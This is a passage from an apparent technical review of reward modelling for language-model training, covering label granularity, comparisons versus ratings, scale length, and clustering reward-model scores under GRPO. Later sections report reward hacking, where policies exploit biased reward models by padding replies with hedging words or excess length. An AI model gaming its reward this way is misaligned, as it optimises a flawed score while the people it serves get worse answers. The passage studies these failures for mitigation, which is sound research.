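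They also tested adding a coarse label to pairwise choices. Each response was marked as good, normal or bad, and training concentrated the ratings of good responses in 7 to 9, normal ones in 4 to 6 and bad ones in 1 to 3. On role-playing conversations with manual quality labels, adding the label raised the share of correctly ranked pairs from 71.3% to 72.1%, or from 74.4% to 75.8% when the training data also included general preference pairs. For general data, an AI model assigned most of the quality labels, and people made simple corrections. With these labels, accuracy rose on a benchmark with checkable answers but fell on RewardBench for all four model sizes.

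The quality labels help because they are coarse in a different way from the choices. The researchers also used the quality labels to weight pairs by 1, 3 or 10 in a scaled Bradley-Terry loss. On the two sets of training data, models trained with this loss ranked 0.6 and 1.5 percentage points more pairs correctly than models trained with the ordinary loss. HelpSteer2-Preference also found an advantage from scaling.

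### From better labels to better policies

Higher accuracy on benchmark pairs doesn't show that a policy can train against the reward model for longer before quality falls. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly to improve a language model's outputs. If they are right, grades are useful only when they improve the ranking.

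The argument holds for best-of-n sampling. It is less convincing for reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the initial policy, because the size of the gaps then matters. In the earlier example with three options, the overrated option ranked first in both cases, but the policy chose it about half the time when it led by 0.41 and almost always when it led by 10.

Several researchers have tested finer labels with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO calculates a response's reward from the policy itself, as a constant times the logarithm of how many times more likely the response has become since the start of training. It then applies the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss to these rewards, so hard labels again favour ever wider gaps between the rewards of the preferred and rejected responses.

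Wang and colleagues trained policies on HelpSteer2-Preference using DPO versions of the ordinary, margin and scaled losses. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model compares each response with one from a baseline model, the policies scored 40.4, 41.1 and 41.0, with standard errors of about 1.7. On Arena Hard, a set of more difficult prompts, they scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9. Reducing the human grades to which response won therefore made no measurable difference to these policies' scores.

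Changing the label format had a larger effect. With winners derived from the separate helpfulness ratings instead of the direct comparisons, ordinary DPO scored only 32.6 on AlpacaEval and 47.7 on Arena Hard. About a quarter of the pairs have equal ratings and therefore no winner, which may explain some of the loss.

Two papers from 2024 make stronger claims for finer labels. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* trains models on the size of the quality difference between two responses, using human and AI feedback. It reports less overfitting, better calibration and better results on kinds of prompt absent from training. The models had 2 to 8 billion parameters, and the 7-billion-parameter model benefited more than the smallest. These results support the idea that graded labels can reduce overfitting, but performance on new prompts does not measure over-optimisation.

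*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) compares coarse and fine versions of the same labels. Google's PaLM 2-L model judged each pair and gave a probability p that the better response would be preferred. The researchers either rounded this to a winner or kept it as a soft label. They used the soft labels in two ways. One was the usual cross-entropy loss with p as the target. The other, geometric averaging, multiplies the reward gap by 2p − 1 inside the ordinary loss:

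loss = −log σ((2p − 1) × g)

The loss multiplies the gap by 0.9 for a pair with p = 0.95 and by 0.1 for a pair with p = 0.55, and a tie has no effect on training. Unlike with the usual soft-label loss, no gap minimizes this loss unless the pair is a tie. The table shows how often PaLM 2-L preferred each policy's responses to its own.

| Task | Winners only | Soft labels, cross-entropy | Soft labels, geometric averaging |
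|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Helpful conversation | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Harmless conversation | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Everyday plans | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |

The same soft labels gave better policies than winner-only labels on all four tasks when the loss used geometric averaging, but worse policies on three of the four when it used cross-entropy. Whether the extra detail in the labels helped therefore depended on the loss.

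The planning task also shows that a policy can predict preferences well and still produce poor plans. The policy trained on winners correctly classified 94.0% of pairs like those in its training data, but only 61.6% of pairs that included GPT-4 responses and 66.3% of pairs that included GPT-3.5 responses. Both uses of soft labels reduced this drop. Cross-entropy had the highest average accuracy but produced the worst plans. The researchers' explanation is that cross-entropy reproduces the preference probabilities faithfully, whereas the performance of a policy that always gives its most likely response depends on the quality of that one response.

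They also say that geometric averaging reduces over-optimisation, because the reward gap grew more slowly than with hard labels. But the reward gap can widen without response quality falling. Training with cross-entropy changed the policy's probabilities less than training with hard labels did, and usually produced worse responses. PaLM 2-L both supplied the labels and judged the results, so a policy could also have scored well by exploiting that model's errors.

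Other methods soften labels without asking annotators for more detail. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) directly targets policies that exploit errors in their rewards. It updates the labels during training so that pairs from poorly covered parts of the data have less influence, an approach similar to the iterative data smoothing of Zhu and colleagues. However, the softness of these labels depends on the training process and doesn't show how strongly a person preferred one response.

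To test whether merging human grades affects over-optimisation, researchers would need to train reward models on the same human labels at several levels of detail, then train a policy against each one and measure true quality throughout. No such study seems to have been published, although one could easily be missed among the many papers from 2025 and 2026. The closest study with human labels is the DPO comparison on HelpSteer2-Preference, but it measured only the selected final policies and had no separate reward model to over-optimise.

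## How the number of answer options changes annotators' errors

Merging grades after collection doesn't affect annotators' judgements, but offering fewer options changes their task, so they may make different mistakes. Experiments suggest that people don't compare two responses by first scoring each one in their heads. If they did, asking for a winner would produce the same errors as asking for two scores and recording only which was higher.

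### Comparing and scoring the same items

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, each with 100 participants. They randomly assigned people to score items one at a time or compare them in pairs. In one task, some people estimated what share of a box a circle filled, while others picked the larger of two circles. The researchers then converted each person's scores for consecutive items into comparisons, counting tied scores as half an error.

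Five tasks had correct answers. The other two asked for opinions about advertising taglines and image-search results, so "error" there means the share of answers on which participants disagreed. Answering by coin toss would give about 50%. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) later revised several of the figures.

| Task | Comparing (2014) | Scoring (2014) | Comparing (revised) | Scoring (revised) |
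|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 6% | 17% |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 13% | 17% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 17% | 20% |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 40% | 42% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 20% | 29% |
| Taglines | 29% | 31% | 44% | 42% |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 31% | 35% |

In the revised figures, comparing still gave fewer errors than scoring in six of the seven tasks, but its most striking advantage, for distances, shrank from 29 percentage points to 3. For taglines, scoring gave slightly fewer errors. Judging taglines is probably the task most like judging a language model's responses, so the evidence for comparing is weakest on the task most relevant here. Comparing had a clear advantage only for circles (11 points) and piano notes (9 points). Differences in strictness between people can't explain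 those two results, because each converted comparison used two scores from the same person.

Participants also finished the comparing version sooner in every task. The median times were 98 seconds against 181 for circles, and 251 against 342 for taglines. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024), 20 participants watched one- or two-second clips of simulated robots and gave about 14.0 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons. Each comparison covers two clips, so they got through 17.4 clips a minute when comparing. Comparing was therefore slower per answer, which seems to contradict Shah and colleagues, but faster per clip, which is closer to what Shah and colleagues measured when they timed whole tasks. A developer who pays by the hour and needs as many labels as possible might still prefer ratings.

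### Why a coarser question can give better data

No calculation on a set of data can increase the information it contains about something else, a theorem of information theory called the data-processing inequality. Winners calculated from scores therefore can't be more informative than the scores. But a direct comparison is a separate measurement with its own noise, not a calculation from scores, so the theorem doesn't limit how small that noise can be.

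Let σ_c be the standard deviation of the noise in one score. The difference between two scores then has noise of √2 × σ_c, or about 1.41σ_c. If people compared items by privately scoring each one, their direct comparisons would be equally noisy. In the 2016 journal version, Shah and his co-authors conclude from the error rates that σ, the noise in a direct comparison, is typically lower than this.

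A choice between two nearly equal items keeps only about 64% of the information, so it is worth more than two scores only if its noise, σ, is below about 1.13σ_c, where σ_c is the noise in each score. That threshold is 20% lower than the noise in the difference between the two scores. When one item is clearly better, the choice needs an even larger noise advantage.

Shah and colleagues also derive a condition for estimating the quality of many items at once. With d items and a large number n of answers, spread evenly over the items or pairs, the average squared error per item under the best method is:

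scoring: σ_c² × d/n

comparing: between a × σ² × d/n and b × σ² × d/n

The factors a and b depend on the noise in the comparisons and on how widely the items differ in quality. Comparing is better if bσ² is less than σ_c², and scoring is better if aσ² is greater than σ_c². Neither condition contains n or d, so once there are enough answers for the theorem to apply, collecting more doesn't change which method is better.

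The theorem leaves a wide range of cases undecided. In the 2014 version, b is never below 80, so the theorem guarantees that comparing is better only if a score is at least about nine times as noisy as a comparison. Lee and Courtade, in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*, later improved the lower limits on the error from comparisons, which makes it easier to prove that scoring is better in a given case.

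The researchers also tested both methods on real answers. They repeatedly drew five people from each group, combined their answers and measured how far the resulting estimates were from the truth. Comparing gave a lower squared error than scoring for distances (0.168 against 0.330) and piano notes (0.444 against 0.508), but a slightly higher one for spelling (0.358 against 0.350). Comparing ranked the items more accurately in all three tasks.

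The large advantage for distances is surprising, since the revised error rates for individual answers differ by only three points. A likely reason is that people disagree about how long a mile is, which affects averages across people but not comparisons between one person's estimates. Preference datasets also usually pool annotators, so the figures for combined answers may be a better guide to those datasets.

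### How often ratings and comparisons disagree

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) used Alpaca-7B, a small language model, to generate five responses to each of 5,200 instructions. Annotators rated single responses from 1 to 7 and, separately, compared pairs, which they could call equal. The researchers converted the ratings into comparisons and checked them against the direct comparisons, using 500 pairs judged by people and about 42,000 judged by GPT-3.5-Turbo.

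| Result for a pair | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Equal ratings, but a winner in the comparison | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Different ratings, but equal in the comparison | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 60% inconsistency, but most of it comes from pairs where people chose a winner in one format and a tie in the other. Opposite winners are much less common. The agreement is still poor, since two unrelated sets of human labels with the same overall answer frequencies would match about 33% of the time. When people named a winner in both formats, they named the same one in only 66% of pairs.

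Some of this inconsistency would occur without any change of format. The researchers also measured how well one person's comparisons matched the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring the table the same way gives 63.1% agreement between human ratings and human comparisons. Changing the format therefore seems to add little to the existing disagreement between people. The two formats agreed far better in HelpSteer2-Preference, where the same people rated and compared the responses in one sitting.

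The frequent ties also show that a scale with many options can still be coarse in practice. If annotators used all seven ratings equally often and independently, two responses would tie 14% of the time. Human ratings tied for 40.8% of pairs and GPT-3.5-Turbo's for 57.4%. The human rate is about what a scale with two or three equally popular options would produce, although some of these ties must reflect responses of similar quality. About 80% of responses received a rating above 4. People often gave a 7, while GPT-3.5-Turbo usually gave a 5 or 6.

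The format can affect what annotators pay attention to, so noise may not be the only reason that comparisons and separate ratings produce opposite winners. In one example, annotators who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull. Annotators who rated the responses separately marked the denser one down heavily for its density and for not following the instructions.

These differences also affect the policy. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to choose the best of 64 responses from Alpaca. When people compared the chosen responses with those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, Alpaca's win rate rose from 33.9% to 39.2% with the reward model trained on ratings and to 45.1% with the one trained on comparisons. When people rated the responses instead, the gains were 5.0 and 4.3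 points respectively, so the advantage of comparisons disappeared. A test that uses only one format can therefore favour reward models trained on that format.

### Varying the number of rating classes

The experiments so far change the kind of question, but White and colleagues kept the question the same and varied the number of possible answers. In their method, a person watches a clip of a simulated robot and puts it in one of several classes, such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". The reward model scores each clip, and the training algorithm sets the boundaries between classes so that each class contains as many clips as the person put there. If the person called 30% of clips "bad", the boundary falls just above the lowest 30% of scores. Training then adjusts the scores to move each clip towards the class the person chose, but not to order clips within a class.

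In an experiment by White and colleagues, one of the researchers rated clips of Cheetah, a simulated running robot, using between two and eight classes. The robot learned to run better with three to seven classes than with two or eight. The researchers suggest that people find it hard to give eight classes distinct meanings and therefore rate less consistently. But each setting had only three training runs, and the only rater knew the purpose of the experiment. The result is compatible with their explanation but can't establish which number of classes is best.

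White and colleagues also ran tests with synthetic ratings that a program calculated from the true reward. Over ten runs per setting, using more classes improved results for Walker, a walking robot, and worsened them for Quadruped, a four-legged one. The program rates consistently, so inconsistent ratings can't explain the decline for Quadruped. The researchers suspect it was caused by the evenly spaced class boundaries they used to generate the ratings.

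Rose, White and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a different pattern with synthetic ratings and the same basic method:

| Robot | Reward with 2 classes | Reward with 6 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | 923 | 931 |
| Quadruped | 149 | 478 |
| Cheetah | 481 | 413 |

For Quadruped, six classes now gave about three times the reward of two, the opposite of the earlier finding. The results also depend heavily on other settings. Lowering the parameter that represents the rater's confidence from 1 to 0.1 cut the six-class reward for Quadruped from 478 to 228. Rose and colleagues attribute drops in performance from extra classes to unbalanced data. Ratings begin while the robot still moves almost at random, so some classes receive many clips and others hardly any. This drawback of finer labels is unrelated to annotators' mistakes, and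 a better training method might remove it.

Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, replaced the human rater with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which rated images of a simulated robot arm. They tried two, three and four rating classes on two tasks, with three runs per setting. Four classes gave the worst results on both tasks. Two worked best for sweeping a puck into a hole, and three worked best for opening a drawer. They point out that the puck is either in the hole or not, whereas a drawer can be partly open. If that explains the difference, the best number of classes depends on how many outcomes the rater can recognise, and no single number will suit every prompt. However, three runs are too few to be confident about differences between such similar numbers of classes, and newer models may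 rate more consistently than Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### Longer scales and reliability

Psychologists have studied the length of rating scales for decades, usually by measuring reliability, which is how closely repeated ratings or ratings by different people agree. Adding options can make annotators give the same answer less often while making their ratings more correlated. Suppose two annotators' impressions of the same responses are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, and each annotator rounds an impression to the nearest available option. They give the same answer 67% of the time with two equally common options, but only about a third of the time with five well-placed options. Yet the correlation between their ratings rises from 0.33 with two options to 0.41 with three and 0.46 with five, close to the 0.5 they would reach without rounding.

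Measuring exact agreement therefore makes short scales look better, even when longer ones preserve more of the annotators' shared judgment. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people judged generated text more consistently on fine-grained scales than on coarse or yes-or-no ones, which the calculation above may explain.

Li and colleagues had twelve graduate students and six language models score 150 items, drawn equally from six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Each rater used all three scales, the students in random order. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which falls when raters order items differently or when one rater gives consistently higher scores. The average human and average model scores agreed best on the 0–5 scale and worst on the 0–10 scale.

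The experiment tested the range of numbers, not how many answers were available, because raters could use fractions on every scale. Someone using the 0–5 scale could answer 3.5 or 3.75, so the result doesn't show that six options are better than eleven. Agreement also didn't fall steadily as the range grew, since the 0–100 scale did better than 0–10, and the best scale differed between benchmarks. The result is a reason to test a scale before using it, particularly when people and language models both provide labels.

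Both groups' average scores were highly reliable on every scale, but averaging hides a lot of individual noise. If one person's scores have a reliability of 0.5, the average of twelve people's scores has a reliability of 0.92, while the average of three has only 0.75. A scale that works well for a panel of twelve may therefore be too noisy for a preference dataset with three annotators per response.

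On tasks with fairly clear criteria, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, the language models usually gave equivalent scores on all three scales. On open-ended tasks, such as judging summaries or conversations, the scores changed much more with the scale, especially for weaker models. So a developer who uses a language model as an annotator can't assume that its scores out of 100, divided by 20, will match the scores it would have given out of 5.

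### The smallest difference annotators can reproduce

The useful number of options depends on how precisely annotators can repeat their own judgements. Suppose an annotator's impression of a response varies between occasions with standard deviation s, and the annotator always picks the nearest option. If the options are w apart, rounding raises the variance of each rating from s² to s² + w²/12. The table assumes normally distributed noise and ignores the ends of the scale.

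| Distance between options | Chance of giving the same rating twice | Variance added by rounding |
|---|---|---|
| s/2 | 14% | 2% |
| s | 27% | 8% |
| 2s | 49% | 33% |
| 4s | 72% | 133% |

Annotators agree more often when the answer options are further apart, but wide spacing also adds error. If s is the standard deviation of an annotator's error before rounding to the nearest option, options spaced s apart increase the error variance by only 8%, while options spaced 4s apart more than double it. Halving the spacing from s would cut that 8% increase by at most 6 percentage points, and would double the number of options that annotators must learn to tell apart.

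A reasonable number of options is therefore the range of quality among the responses divided by s. If the best and worst responses are 5s apart, about five options are enough. Ten would help a little if annotators used them as well as they use five, but would make the labels worse if the extra choices made judgements less consistent, as White and colleagues suspect happened with eight classes. Two options are enough for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a puck is in a hole.

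The same reasoning applies to graded comparisons, where annotators rate the difference between two responses instead of the quality of one. In the small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people often switched to preferring the other response when they had first rated one "slightly better", so splitting that grade further would require a much finer distinction than they could reproduce.

Developers can measure s before they choose a scale by asking annotators to rate a sample of responses on a fine scale, then rate them again several days later. The variance of the difference between the two ratings is about 2s², plus a small amount from rounding. Shah and colleagues recommend a similar pilot, using items with known answers, for choosing between scores and comparisons. Known answers help because repeated ratings alone can't reveal a shared bias, such as a consistent preference for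 longer responses.

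## Rounding the reward model's scores instead of the labels

A reward model returns a score with many decimal places, no matter how few options the annotators had to choose from. Rounding these scores changes only the signal that reaches the policy.

### How a tiny score difference steers the policy

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, has the policy write several responses to each prompt and compares their scores. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) gives the formula that turns a score r into an "advantage":

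advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes a response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose four responses score 0.50, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.50. Their mean is 0.50 and their standard deviation is about 0.007, so the advantages are 0, +1.41, −1.41 and 0. Scores of 5, 6, 4 and 5 would produce the same advantages. If the developer merges the four scores into one level, all the advantages become 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two responses, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference, so a lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 10.

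Random differences in score slow training down but mostly cancel out over many prompts, whereas a consistent bias doesn't. Suppose a reward model scores hedged answers, with words like "possibly", 0.01 higher than equally good confident ones. In a group of eight good answers, four of them hedged, every hedged answer gets an advantage of +1 and every confident one gets −1, the same advantages that four right answers and four wrong ones would get.

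The bias matters far less while the answers still differ in quality. If a group contains a right and a wrong answer in each style, scoring 1.01, 1.00, 0.01 and 0, the advantages are 1.01, 0.99, −0.99 and −1.01, so hedging has little effect. But as the policy improves, more groups contain only right answers, and in those groups the advantages depend only on hedging. We should expect a policy to get better at the task first and pick up the bias later.

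Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call the effect an "illusory advantage" and blame it for image generators getting worse during training. They trained the generator FLUX.1-dev against reward models that score one image at a time. The scores kept rising, but the images became oversaturated with one reward model and unnaturally dark with another. The generator that produced oversaturated images fell from 61.3 to 58.8 on the researchers' own benchmark.

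Leaving out the division helps only partly. Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group mean without dividing, gives advantages of 0, +0.01, −0.01 and 0 in the first example. These are small, but a consistent bias adds up over thousands of updates. The penalty for moving away from the initial policy doesn't necessarily prevent this. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that even a small reward gap can shift a lot of probability when the penalty is weak. With a penalty weight of β, the best policy multiplies each response's initial probability by e^(score/β). If β is 0.01, a score gap of 0.02 multiplies the favoured response's probability relative to the other's by 7.4.

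### Discriminative ability and specificity

Reward-model benchmarks usually test whether the better of two responses scores higher. Viswanathan and colleagues also test whether equally good responses get similar scores. They assume each prompt's responses fall into a limited number of quality classes, and they treat score gaps up to a tolerance ε as ties. *Discriminative ability* is the chance that a response from a better class scores higher by more than ε. *Specificity* is the chance that two responses from the same class score within ε of each other, and oversensitivity is 1 minus specificity.

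A reward model can be perfect on the first measure and very poor on the second. In their simplest model, a response's score is the level for its class plus noise. The levels are one unit apart, and the noise is spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, so the classes never overlap and a better response always scores higher. For responses from neighbouring classes:

discriminative ability = 1 − ε²/2

specificity = ε(2 − ε)

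| Treatment of the scores | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, no tolerance | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Raw, tolerance 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| Raw, tolerance 2/3 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Two levels, threshold midway between the classes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a tolerance of 0.1, the reward model almost never misses a real difference, but it treats 81% of equally good pairs as different. A wider tolerance reduces these false differences but misses more real ones, and the average of the two measures never exceeds 5/6. A threshold midway between two classes avoids both errors, because it separates the classes without splitting either.

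The threshold does better because it encodes where one class ends and the next begins, which the tolerance does not. If the threshold is too close to one class by a fraction δ of the distance between levels, and both classes are equally common, the average falls to 1 − δ + δ²/2. At δ = 0.25 that is 0.78, which is below the best result for raw scores. The threshold beats the best tolerance only if δ is less than about 0.18.

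With normally distributed noise, the classes overlap and no threshold separates them perfectly. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that the midway threshold still has the higher average at any tolerance below the distance between the classes, but merging can lower discriminative ability considerably. When that distance is four standard deviations of the noise, discriminative ability falls from 0.998 (with no tolerance) to 0.955. At two standard deviations, it falls from 0.92 to 0.71.

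The proofs cover two quality classes with equally noisy scores, and they assume that quality falls into discrete classes. Viswanathan and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that people can perceive only a limited number of differences. That seems right when a prompt asks who won Wimbledon, since an answer is either correct or not. It is less convincing for an essay, which might improve in many small steps with no natural threshold between them.

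Where the assumption holds, merging scores resembles value granulation more closely than merging labels does. Like the temperature intervals in the health-club example, coarser scores remove small differences that a learner, here the policy, would otherwise exploit. Merging loses nothing only if every score in a level stands for the same quality, which resembles the condition in Yang and Webb's theorem.

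### Finding the levels without knowing the classes

In practice nobody knows where the classes lie. Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them separately for each group of responses, with a method they call reward clustering:

1. The reward model scores each response four more times, with a random 2% of its units switched off each time. This technique, Monte Carlo dropout, gives a rough standard deviation for each score.
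2. For every pair of responses, the algorithm calculates the probability that their true scores differ by less than a set distance, Δ.
3. It merges responses into clusters, but only while every pair inside a cluster has a probability above a cutoff, p*.
4. It ranks the clusters by average score and replaces each score with its cluster's rank.

We can try this on seven answers to the Wimbledon question, using published scores from the reward model Skywork V1 and the researchers' settings for it, Δ = 10 and p* = 0.8. If dropout gives every score a standard deviation of 2, two answers can share a cluster when their scores are less than about 7.6 apart.

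| Answer | Correct | Raw score | Advantage, raw | Level | Advantage, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | yes | −1.3 | +1.39 | 2 | +1.15 |
| Barbora Strýcová | yes | −1.7 | +1.34 | 2 | +1.15 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | yes | −8.2 | +0.52 | 2 | +1.15 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | yes | −15.4 | −0.38 | 1 | −0.87 |
| Jack Sock | no | −18.8 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.87 |
| Robert Farah | yes | −19.3 | −0.87 | 1 | −0.87 |
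| Martina Hingis | no | −21.9 | −1.20 | 1 | −0.87 |

Merging helps at the top, where Hsieh now gets the same score as Djokovic. At the bottom it groups two correct answers with two wrong ones, and Cabal's correct answer gets a penalty more than twice as large as before. Clustering can't fix the error when the reward model scores a right answer among the wrong ones. It also separates Hsieh and Cabal, which are only 7.2 points apart. That is close enough to share a cluster, but each is closer to other answers, so they end up on different levels with a large difference in advantage.

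The distance Δ and the cutoff p* need different values for different reward models. Viswanathan and colleagues chose them using 13 handwritten prompts whose answers they had sorted into classes. They found that varying the number of dropout samples between 3 and 12 made almost no difference. The extra scoring made training about 15% slower.

### A test with several right answers

RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, has a "Ties" section in which a prompt can have several correct answers alongside at least three incorrect ones. Viswanathan and colleagues treated all the correct answers as equally good and all the incorrect ones as equally bad. They set the tolerance at 10% of the spread of scores for each prompt, which worked best for the raw scores in most cases. The table gives percentages.

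| Reward model | Discriminative ability, raw | Merged | Specificity, raw | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 | 97.4 | 42.4 | 52.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 | 96.0 | 45.2 | 50.4 |
| GRM | 97.0 | 82.6 | 41.4 | 78.5 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 | 85.4 | 35.4 | 56.0 |

Clustering raised the average of the two measures for all four reward models. The average weights both measures equally, but one kind of pair may be far more common than the other for a given policy. If we instead count the pairs a reward model handles correctly, clustering GRM's scores increases that count when more than 28% of pairs contain equally good responses. For the other three models, the thresholds are between 15% and 29%.

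The position of the cutoff mattered as much as the theory predicts. Splitting each prompt's scores at the median gave a lower average than the raw scores for every reward model, with discriminative ability of only 66% to 68%. A prompt rarely has exactly half of its answers correct, so a median split usually divides either the correct or the incorrect answers between the two groups.

Two other figures make the result less impressive. The benchmark's usual accuracy measure requires every correct answer to score above every incorrect one, and clustering lowered it from 83% to 35% for GRM and from 99% to 75% for Skywork V1. A prompt fails if even one wrong answer is in the same cluster as a right one. The paper's appendix also gives a specificity of 43.6% for Skywork V1 with the default settings, while the main table gives 52.5%. If the lower figure is right, clustering barely changed that reward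 model's specificity.

### A planted preference for hedging

To test whether merging protects a policy, Viswanathan and colleagues built reward models with a known flaw. Most training pairs contrasted a response that followed the instructions with one in the same style that didn't. In the remaining pairs (10% of the data in one version and 20% in the other), the two responses were equally correct and the label favoured the hedged one. They then trained policies against the raw and the clustered scores, with three runs per setting.

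With raw scores, the policies first got better at following instructions and then got worse. The decline was mild with 10% hedging pairs. With 20%, the policy filled its answers with hedging words at the expense of the task. By training step 112, it was repeating "possibly" throughout its reply to a riddle that it thought described a casino. On the same riddle, the policy trained on clustered scores hedged a little at first, then settled on a plain answer by step 64 and kept it. Across the test prompts, clustering allowed some hedging but preserved performance on the task.

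Clipping extreme scores worked well with 10% of hedging pairs and failed badly with 20%. The researchers suspect that clipping reduced the reward for the task instead of the reward for hedging. That fits how clipping works, because it leaves a small bonus for style unchanged but shrinks the gap between right and wrong answers.

Coarser labels would not have prevented any of this, because the labels were already pairwise choices and the bias was in the choice of winner. Labelling the equally correct pairs as ties would have worked, but only because the researchers knew which pairs those were. Clustering doesn't require knowing this, but it works only if the bonus for hedging stays smaller than the reward for being right. Hard labels set no limit on the bonus, so this isn't guaranteed.

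Planted flaws of this kind also harm policies in other settings. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave AI judges a bias towards certain words, self-praise or formatting. Policies trained with these judges scored between 23.7 and 27.3 on the benchmark closest to their training, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without the bias.

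Public reward models also have biases about hedging, sometimes in the opposite direction. In *HARVE* (2026), one small GRM model scored the good answer above a version with the hedges removed in only 21% of pairs. Merging the scores could at best produce a tie here, even though the two answers are not equally good.

### Training against four public reward models

In the last experiment, Viswanathan and colleagues used four reward models as their developers had released them. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on 60,000 prompts, half of them instruction-following and mathematics problems and half from real conversations. They used two penalty weights and three random seeds, and tested the policies on three benchmarks. They report that clustered scores did significantly better than raw scores in 10 of the resulting 24 comparisons and significantly worse in none.

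The table shows accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, with the standard deviation over the three runs. The model scored 47.2 before this training.

| Reward model | Weak penalty (0.01), raw | Merged | Strong penalty (0.05), raw | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 ± 1.3 | 49.6 ± 0.5 | 51.9 ± 0.3 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 ± 1.6 | 47.8 ± 1.5 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 33.4 ± 28.3 |
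| GRM | 39.5 ± 0.9 | 45.9 ± 1.4 | 48.5 ± 0.3 | 49.0 ± 0.5 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 ± 27.0 | 38.0 ± 2.3 | 20.8 ± 16.8 | 45.1 ± 1.5 |

"Significantly" means only that the averages differ by more than the standard deviations can account for, which is a loose standard with three runs. It can also exclude large losses. With Skywork V2 and the strong penalty, clustering lowered the average by 18 points because one run collapsed. Judging by the figures, two runs scored near 50 and one near 1. The policy in the collapsed run had started to answer the worked examples in the prompt instead of the question. The drop doesn't count as significant because the collapse also inflated the standard deviation. Under the same rule, a gain of 19 points from clustering with ArmoRM and the weak penalty doesn't count either.

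Clustering helped most with ArmoRM and GRM, whose raw scores harmed the policies most. It helped little or not at all with the two Skywork models. For GRM, a stronger penalty worked better than clustering. Raising the penalty from 0.01 to 0.05 lifted the raw-score policy from 39.5 to 48.5, while clustering at 0.01 reached 45.9, still below the untrained model. ArmoRM provides better evidence for clustering, since the stronger penalty alone left its policies at about 21.

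All these results come from one base model and one algorithm. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so it probably benefits more from merging than an algorithm that doesn't. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments with another model or algorithm.

### Echo-N1 and a bounded reward

Half a year earlier, *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had reported a similar finding from work on an AI companion. The team trained a 72-billion-parameter reward model, WorldPM, to judge empathetic replies. In its training data the better replies were usually longer, and the reward model learned to favour length. When the team used its raw score as the reward, the policy began exploiting this after about 3,000 samples. Its replies soon grew to the maximum length while the reward rose sharply. This is a case of reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the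 reward.

Zhang and colleagues then changed the reward to the probability that the policy's reply beats a fixed, high-quality reference answer. This keeps the reward between 0 and 1, and delayed the hacking until about 4,000 samples. Next they replaced the probability with a plain win or loss. They report that this delayed the hacking further, but they show only training curves and don't quantify the delay or report repeated runs.

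Rounding probably delayed the hacking because extra length no longer raised the reward once a reply counted as a win. A reply with a 90% chance of beating the reference gets the same reward as one with a 99% chance. Extra length can still lift a reply from just below the threshold to above it, which would explain why the hacking was only delayed. The removal of tiny differences can't explain the delay, because the bias in this case was large.

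Bounding and merging therefore deal with different errors. A bound limits what a policy can gain from an extreme score, but it keeps small differences, which GRPO then enlarges. If two replies score 4 and 5 points above the reference, their bounded rewards are 0.982 and 0.993, but their advantages are −1 and +1. A win-or-loss reward gives both replies a 1, so both advantages are 0.

### Ranking, discounting and compressing

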